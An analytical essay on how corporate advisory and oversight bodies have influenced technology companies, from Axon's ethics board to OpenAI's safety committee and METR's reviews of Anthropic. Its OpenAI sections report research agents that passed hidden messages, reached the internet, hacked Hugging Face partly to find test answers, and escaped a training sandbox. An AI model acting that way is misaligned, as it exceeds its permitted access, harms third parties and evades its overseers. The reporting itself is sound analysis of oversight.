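Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new products, not to approve them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. It then had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. Members could each receive up to $15,000 a year. New York University's Policing Project, a police accountability centre, ran the meetings and wrote the reports. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

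Axon's panel was stronger on paper than the British defence ministry's. Axon promised to consult it before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to tell it what data had been used to train the company's models. Members sent the engineers written questions and reported that Axon had never refused them information. They also wanted to review proposed products before design began. One early problem was that Axon shared so much information that its presentations took up most of the meetings.

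Members of Axon's ethics board signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but had to keep what they knew confidential if Axon dropped it before production. So if the board talked Axon out of a product early, it could not say so. Members believed that their advice had changed which products Axon developed, but outsiders cannot check the cases that never became public.

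Axon had also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, some because of the agreements. In April 2018 about 40 campaign groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the new board. They said real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical under any safeguards, and that the board would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to people from heavily policed communities. The board printed the letter in its first report and accepted that its membership was less diverse than it should be.

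### The advice against face recognition

The first report dealt mainly with face matching, in which software compares a face on camera with a database of known people. Members examined three uses they thought might be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting a small number of people on a local "most wanted" list. All three raised more difficulties than members had expected. For instance, the board could not say how much good the first use would do because it did not know how often police took drivers to the station just to identify them.

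The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said police should not have the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board also distrusted accuracy claims such as 99%, because these figures mean little without details of the lighting, the distance and whether the camera was moving.

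A very good accuracy figure can mislead when police scan a crowd. Suppose officers' cameras capture 10,000 faces in a day, five of which belong to wanted people. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, it flags about ten innocent people and at most five wanted ones. At least two-thirds of its alerts are therefore wrong, even though it correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people. The makers can tune it to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more wanted people.

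Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the advice when the report came out in June 2019. He said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time" (quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*).

This pledge does less well on the four-part test than might be expected, given that it is often cited as the board's main success. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, though it was following the research closely. At most, the pledge closed off an option that the company wanted to keep open. Campaigners had also been demanding a ban for more than a year. Still, the pledge put sales at risk, because police forces wanted the technology and a competitor could have sold it to them. The board probably turned a vague reluctance into a public commitment, which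 Axon kept for more than six years.

The board's objection to a tool for collecting data from social media sites may be a better case, since the tool was real and Axon withdrew it. Few details are public. The main evidence is the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Its signatories had no wish to flatter Axon by then, but they had reason to show that their years on the board had achieved something.

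### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 or a little earlier, Axon told its ethics board about an idea for a drone that could fire a Taser. Police would use it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it, or would use force more often because a drone made it easy to do from a distance. In spring 2022 they voted eight to four against even a limited pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began to write a public report.

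On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with live-streaming cameras and AI to detect attacks. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Members who heard about the announcement shortly beforehand pleaded with the company not to go ahead.

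The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) announced on 6 June that nine of the 13 members had resigned. They said they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, because they knew the board was only advisory. This time the company had also broken its promise to consult them. If the board's membership had not changed since the vote, at least one of the nine had not voted against the pilot, which suggests that being bypassed mattered to them as much as the drone did.

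Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. The vote had failed to stop it, so the members achieved more by leaving than by advising. Others also put pressure on Axon. The digital rights group EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers was among the nine, had urged people to question Smith in an online discussion about the drones, and many did. A plan to put armed drones in schools might well have collapsed even without an ethics board. But the resignations made it harder for Axon to treat its critics as people who didn't understand the product, since the members who resigned had been discussing it with the company for over a year.

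### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council sees a limited number of early-stage products each year.

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras, which began the next day with up to 50 officers. The software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another of 724 people wanted for serious crimes. The Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that the trial would run only in daylight and that officers would not know when the software found a match. Trained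 staff would review the matches later at the station. Officers were therefore not supposed to stop anyone in the street because of an alert, which removed the most immediate danger.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that the 2019 decision had been a pause. He wrote that the technology had since become significantly more accurate and the rules for overseeing it clearer. He also argued that because police already used it elsewhere, a careful company ought to find out how to do it properly. He described the trial as research, not a product launch, and cited a survey in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people.

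Smith was right that the old board had left the question open. Its advice was about the technology of 2019, and it had promised to reconsider if reliability improved. Some of its other advice appears in the new design.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | What Axon and the police said in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy in real conditions | Accuracy had improved significantly, and the trial would test it in the field |
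| Equal performance across races and other groups | Distance, lighting and angle could still affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Few false matches where police might act on them | Axon tuned the system to avoid them, even if it missed some people on the list |
| No stored record of everyone scanned | The system would immediately discard faces that did not resemble anyone on the list |
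| Limits on what customers could do with it | Each police force would choose its own list |
| Open public debate before police adopted it | The police commission had reviewed the trial in September; the public heard the day before it began |

The second row is the most awkward for Axon, because the board had called unequal performance a "complete non-starter" in 2019 and a promise of human review does not remove the inequality. A trial to measure the problem is reasonable only if somebody publishes the results. Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, told the Associated Press that Axon should disclose its evaluations, and that neither police agencies nor vendors should make such a decision on their own.

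Axon at first declined to say who supplied its facial recognition software. In spring 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* named the supplier as the Israeli company Corsight AI, based on documents that CBC News obtained. A fault had stopped the matching for a week during the trial, and the police had asked for three more weeks to make up for it. Police in Essex, England, had earlier paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment identified possible demographic bias.

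The trial also led to a legal dispute over whether the police needed approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. They sent her their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. They said they had to submit the assessment but did not need her permission. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* quotes McLeod's reply that "there is no exception in the act for pilots". She was still reviewing the project the following April, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

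The police had said that their commission and a committee of chiefs would study the results before deciding whether to test further in 2026, according to the Municipal Information Network (2025). In April the commission's chair was still expecting a report. That November, *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, described the trial but did not report how often the software was right. The police do not appear to have published any accuracy figures either. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the technology has improved enough to meet the 2019 conditions.

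Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the trial. The old board's reports would probably have included both.

### Google's council and DeepMind's health reviewers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on hard questions about the company's AI principles, such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Some critics also objected to another member, who headed a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew after a few days. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

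The council changed nothing, because it never gave any advice. Google's employees had changed a decision the year before. After thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had advantages the council lacked, since they knew about the work and the company needed them and could hardly dismiss them all. But in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

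DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014, went further with the reviewers of its health business. It appointed them in 2016, after the press revealed that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had given DeepMind records on about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. As in security work, the data was confidential and the public had to trust somebody else to look at it. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the unpaid panel. DeepMind gave the reviewers access to its work, a budget to commission their own investigations and the freedom to publish an annual report.

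The reviewers used these powers to hire a security firm, which tested DeepMind's systems and found only minor weaknesses. Their first report, in July 2017, criticised the company's early agreement with the Royal Free and its failure to involve patients sooner. The same week, Britain's data regulator ruled that the hospital trust had broken data protection law. DeepMind published its later contracts with hospitals and began consulting patients, as the reviewers wanted. The regulator and the newspapers were pushing the company in the same direction, so although the reviewers probably had some influence, nobody could separate it from the effect of this other pressure.

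In their second report, published in June 2018, the reviewers asked how DeepMind intended to make money from health care and how far it would remain separate from Google. Google answered the second question in November, when it announced that it was taking over the team behind the app. The reviewers' work ended, on the grounds that a panel designed for a British business no longer suited a global one. They had raised the right issue but had no power over the decision. Their budget and their right to publish both depended on a part of the company that its owner could reorganise at any time.

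### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created a board that is much harder to dissolve. The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, decides whether particular posts should stay up. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, formally appoint the board's members and can remove them for misconduct but not for their rulings.

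Meta must comply with the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It may refuse the board's policy recommendations, but it must reply to them publicly within 60 days.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on his Facebook page. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. That June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove it, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but this recommendation was not binding. Meta declined it in August, saying that a suspension would not be consistent with its policies.

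Donald Trump's suspension was closer to a matter of policy. Facebook suspended him indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. A month later Facebook set the suspension at two years and published rules for similar cases. This is good evidence of influence on the four-part test, because the company had planned to leave the length open and it is hard to see who else would have made it set an end date.

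In a December 2025 report on its first five years, the board said Meta had carried out or made progress on about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The figure has the usual weaknesses of an adoption count, but it is easier to check because Meta must reply to the recommendations, and readers can compare each one with Meta's answer.

Meta also made its largest recent change without waiting for advice. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess those effects, but it could not restore the old rules. Like the Dutch commission that approves intelligence operations one at a time, the board is limited to individual cases, and it reviews a much smaller share of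 the decisions. Users send it hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and it decides a few dozen.

Meta's board deals with speech, and its powers might not transfer easily to security. Anyone can read and debate a disputed post, but a panel reviewing a weapon or a surveillance tool may need secret test results. Restoring or removing one post also costs Meta almost nothing. A company would find it much harder to promise to obey a board that could cancel a product after two years of work.

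### Resignation as a power

Members of a purely advisory board can always resign and say why, a power that does not come from the company. Resigning publicly works best when the company has used the members' names to reassure people, and when the plan they object to is public and still easy to reverse. All of that was true of Axon in June 2022. It had no drones in schools yet, so pausing the plan caused it little more than embarrassment. The number of resignations also mattered, because the company could have dismissed one as a personal disagreement, but not nine out of 13.

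Some other resignations achieved less because of their timing. Michael Wessells left the psychologists' task force after the association had adopted its report, and Lanny Davis left the White House privacy board when a reform was already moving through Congress. A resignation seems to add force to an existing dispute more often than it starts one. It would achieve even less in a secret programme, where members might not be allowed to say why they resigned.

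Board members can threaten to resign for years, but they can resign only once. Suppose a member of a police technology board dislikes a drone that follows cars. If she resigns over it in March, she will not be there in October when the company proposes to arm it. If she stays, the company may conclude that she will put up with a lot, and she may gradually come to agree. There is no obviously right moment to leave, and a company can make the choice harder by moving in small steps, whereas Axon took such a large step that the choice was easy.

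Resignation also removes the people most willing to object and lets the company choose their successors. The nine who left Axon gave up what they called "an unparalleled view" of what the makers of police technology were planning. They had learned about the drone in 2021, more than a year before the public did. By 2025 Friedman was asking for evaluations through a news agency, when he could once have requested them at a meeting.

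The board was always going to struggle to make its advice on face recognition last. The 2019 pledge applied only "at this time", and Axon alone had the authority to decide when that time was over. The pledge was temporary partly because the advice was sound, since a recommendation based on the state of a technology should change when the technology does. But the board had not secured the right to judge whether Axon had met the conditions it set, and after 2022 most of the people who wrote those conditions had left the board.

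Some of the practical obstacles are also disappearing. In 2019 the board noted that a body camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning for a whole shift, so an officer would have to trigger each scan and might first have to justify it. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a camera with 20% more battery life and 25 times the processing power for AI, partly to run "new AI tools" that the company has yet to develop. The announcement mentioned the ethics council but not face recognition.

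## Boards with formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body with more power than Axon's ethics board, which only ever advised. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Both companies also have advisory groups that are much more like Axon's board.

| Body | Written power | Use on the public record | Not public |
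|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review safety practices; require changes, including halting a release | Two formal requests to delay a model | Which models, and why |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors | Has chosen directors | Whether it has affected a decision on a model |
| OpenAI's council on well-being | Advise | A unanimous warning, which reached the press | How far the warning delayed the product |
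| Anthropic's national security council | Advise | None | What it has advised |

### Where OpenAI's committee sits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for about a year and let it proceed in return for commitments from OpenAI.

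One commitment was to keep the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can do this even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is broader than that of the Dutch commission, which can refuse only what it finds unlawful.

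The committee was much weaker when OpenAI created it in May 2024. It could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Altman left the committee that September and it gained the authority to delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. The change followed the committee's own recommendations after a 90-day review, so its first clear success was an increase in its own authority.

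The Decoder named the four members at that point. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

If they are the same four, three also sit on the board of the corporation they oversee. Kolter is the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who is not on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two AI policy groups who had opposed the restructuring. The campaign also points out that D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who served only the nonprofit.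 It had not named one by September.

The committee has broad formal access. Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive. The nonprofit also has a right of access to the corporation's models and employees. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The British intelligence committee, by contrast, had nine posts for staff who could read the files.

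In May 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it did not. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the corporation on safety.

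### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from the same trial, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

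This testimony helped OpenAI, which needed to show that the nonprofit still restrained the business. But the requests probably happened much as Kolter described them, because he was under oath and a witness who wanted to exaggerate would likely have claimed more than two.

It is harder to say whether these delays count as influence on the four-part test. OpenAI planned to release a model, the committee asked for a delay, and the release was late. Nobody has said publicly which models these were, what worried the committee, or what OpenAI did with the extra time. If a release was delayed a week so that engineers could finish a test, OpenAI would probably have delayed it anyway. The lack of resistance is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

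It is also unclear how often the committee could have objected and did not, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate. Kolter's account of the informal delays resembles the British Judicial Commissioners' queries. A committee that has the power to order a halt can achieve a lot just by asking questions.

The terms of this power are also partly secret. The committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of that phrase. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed the contract that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. The public documents don't show whether it had the right to do so.

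### The escape that a release veto did not cover

An incident that summer was a harder test of the committee's power. In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. It ran many copies as agents, each working on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and then to reach the internet.

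An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity knocked out the store on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the company's tests of hacking ability. Within days, agents stuck on the tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, partly to look for answers. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

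The power to halt releases was not much use here, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The committee oversees both development and deployment, and the measures it can require might include stopping a test, but halting a release is the only one named in the published terms.

The committee would also have needed to know what was happening. Kolter is guaranteed only the information that the corporation's directors receive, and directors can't pass on what managers haven't understood. According to Not For Private Gain, responders had linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about that or anything else before the attack.

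### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and restarted ten days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to launch, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

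The second reason relied on an existing rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Under that policy, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions, so managers act first. Not For Private Gain complains that the framework had never set out what the safeguards at that level should be, so staff had to improvise them for Astra.

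Neither of OpenAI's two long posts in August mentions the committee. The company had said in July that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, which is a real role, but one that starts after the attack.

The new emergency procedure also leaves out the committee. If automated monitoring detects something serious, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same arrangement. This makes sense, because four part-time directors can't be expected to respond at any hour and read an agent's logs within 30 minutes.

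A committee has more time to decide on restarting a model than on stopping one, because a model that is already switched off does no harm while the committee takes a week to read the evidence. Its review is also useful because the people who want the model back on are usually the ones who wrote the schedule. OpenAI said it was drawing up clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not say whether the committee would have either power.

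OpenAI paused training again in September. It announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's incident report instead linked the pause to a research model that escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the environment's internet filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

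OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had further safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that by the time the company confirmed training was running again, it had barred frontier training from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers.

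There seems to be no public evidence that the committee asked for either pause. Kolter's testimony suggests that it does press for things in private, so it may have pressed for both pauses that way. But the objection that the four-part test requires is missing, and other explanations are sufficient without it. OpenAI's models had attacked another company in public, its own policy required safeguards for Astra, and a second model had then got out.

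### Whether the committee is strong enough

OpenAI and the attorneys general have a reasonable case for the arrangement. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's members get their seats from the nonprofit, so Altman can't dismiss them the way a defence secretary can dismiss a Pentagon board. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, advance notice of significant governance changes, whereas Axon's board had no comparable official to complain to.

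In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. In 2026 the campaign rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases but "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack.

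That second rating is the weaker part of their case, because people who care only about the mission can still misread an alert. The complaint about staff is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A committee that learns about a problem from the managers it oversees will tend to learn about it when they do, and in July the managers learned about it after Hugging Face had made it public.

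### Anthropic's trust

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted experts in AI and ethics to have a say in who ran the company. The trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value, which lets it elect and remove directors, but it has no veto over models. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages to a majority of the board.

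According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. They therefore control their membership much as JASON does, and no president or chief executive can disable the trust by leaving seats empty. The rules are also meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

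The trust has publicly used its main power, which is to choose board members. Its choices include Jay Kreps, a founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. It has not publicly removed anyone. The trustees also advise the board and management, according to Anthropic's announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had become a trustee. Nobody outside knows what that advice has been or whether management followed it.

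### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its securities filing of 26 October left the trust with its majority of the board but gave the seven founders control of almost everything else. Through a company they jointly own, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on those matters, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure.

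Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not weaken the founders' vote. That vote lapses only if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust could choose directors who then dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven founders, but the other founders would still outvote every other shareholder.

Directors chosen by the trust and the founders can block each other on large decisions. Under Delaware law a merger ordinarily needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the directors could refuse to propose a sale of the company, and the founders could vote one down. The founders' vote also protects Anthropic from outside investors who might want it to release models faster. But the founders run the company, so the people the trust is supposed to check have the final say on whatever the trust does not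 control.

The trust's other weak point is that shareholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority votes to do so. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might leave the trust with little real power, since investors could rewrite it as soon as it did something they disliked. The lawyers had called the provision a "failsafe" against trustees who behave badly. Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

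The founders' new share may have changed who benefits from this provision. Suppose an amendment needs 75% of the votes and the founders' share counts towards it. Investors could not reach 75% without the founders, who hold more than half the votes. The founders would need only about half of the remaining votes. The trust would then be safer from investors than it was in 2023, but would depend more on the goodwill of the seven founders. The filing confirms that the trust's power has no end date and that it can be amended.

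### Choosing directors is not deciding on a model

A trust can influence what sort of people decide whether to release a model, but it will rarely be able to make that decision itself. Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on Thursday, and on Monday a trustee becomes convinced that it is dangerous. She can telephone the directors. If they disagree, she must persuade the other trustees to replace some of them, and the new directors must then meet and overrule the managers. By then the model will probably have been on sale for weeks.

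The trustees are normally even further removed from the decision. Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in October 2024 left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who is also an employee.

The trust's power is broader than the OpenAI committee's because it chooses directors, who decide budgets, which models to train and who is chief executive. None of these decisions depends on a release date. A trust that chose directors well could have more influence on safety over five years than a committee that delayed two models. That influence would be very hard to trace, since the directors would make the decisions themselves.

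OpenAI's history suggests that control of the board can fail just when someone uses it. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had clear authority to do it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. (The fourth was D'Angelo.)

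If a trust chose directors to do something similar at Anthropic, it would face the same difficulty. But delaying one model for a month is a much smaller demand, and staff are less likely to threaten to resign over it.

### The councils that only advise

OpenAI introduced its council on well-being on 14 October 2025. Its eight members study how technology affects emotions and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role is "to advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would remain accountable for its choices.

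Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that his staff had not expected the announcement.

The council unanimously opposed the plan. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, that the company kept working on it anyway. At one point, its age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults.

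In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to focus on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It insisted the feature was still coming.

The case more or less meets the first three parts of the four-part test, since there was a plan, a recorded objection and a postponement. It does not meet the fourth, because an age check that fails for one child in eight and a more profitable product would both be good reasons to wait even if eight experts had not complained. The council may have helped employees who already disliked the idea to argue against it. If OpenAI had been required even to reply to the council, it would have had to explain why it was continuing. Instead, the public learned about the objection because somebody told a newspaper.

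OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would create another advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, to bring experienced cyber defenders into closer contact with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Such a group could help engineers understand how attackers think, but it would not have the power to block a model's release.

Anthropic set up its national security advisory council in August 2025. Its members include former senators and former senior defence and intelligence officials, and its job is partly to help the company find government uses for its models, so it is at least as much a source of contacts and expertise as a restraint. In February 2026 President Trump ordered an end to the government's contracts with Anthropic. The order directly concerned the council's subject, but any advice its members gave before or after it is not public.

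## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust learn about a model mainly from the managers who built it. An outside evaluator is supposed to examine the model directly, but it can't halt a release or replace a director, so its influence depends on what the company lets it see and publish.

The fullest public record is of reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies whether the developers of AI agents are on track to lose control of them. According to its website, donations provide most of its funding and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore offend a lab without losing funding, but it can only review labs that give it access.

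### How a review works

METR reviews Anthropic by agreement, and the terms have varied. In outline:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a question, on what the evaluator may see, and on what the company may remove from the published text.
2. The company hands over documents or data, and may let its staff give interviews.
3. The evaluator writes a draft, which the company reads before publication. The company can suggest corrections and black out confidential material. Under some agreements it can block the whole thing.
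4. The evaluator publishes, and states whether the company removed anything.
5. The company decides how to respond.

Two of METR's reviews in autumn 2026 show how much the terms can differ.

| | October: misalignment | November: research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, the private risk report and about fifteen interviews |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Redact it or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
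| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The misalignment review

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company spent about 60 pages arguing that the risk of catastrophe from this was low. The argument had eight main claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concerned how Anthropic trained the models and whether its monitoring would catch bad behaviour. (One section was a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.)

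Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

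METR's agreement will therefore soon be out of date, because models become more capable. A headline saying that METR agreed the risk was low would be accurate but would omit this limitation, which matters most for the next model.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review and did not use it. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and said that none changed its conclusions. The bluntness of the text suggests that the veto didn't intimidate anyone much, though nobody can know what METR would have written without it. The larger limitation was that the three reviewers worked only from the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not independently check its facts.

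This review's influence is unproven on the four-part test. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the July models, so it did not object to a particular plan that Anthropic could then have changed.

An earlier review is a better candidate. In May METR (2026) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision. Hardly anyone else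 could have spotted a miscounted answer in an internal survey, so METR probably deserves the credit for any correction. That correction would be to the report, though, and would come after the model was already on sale.

### How fast Anthropic's research is going

METR had far better access for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks from 12 August, and drew on data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Anthropic also showed METR forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

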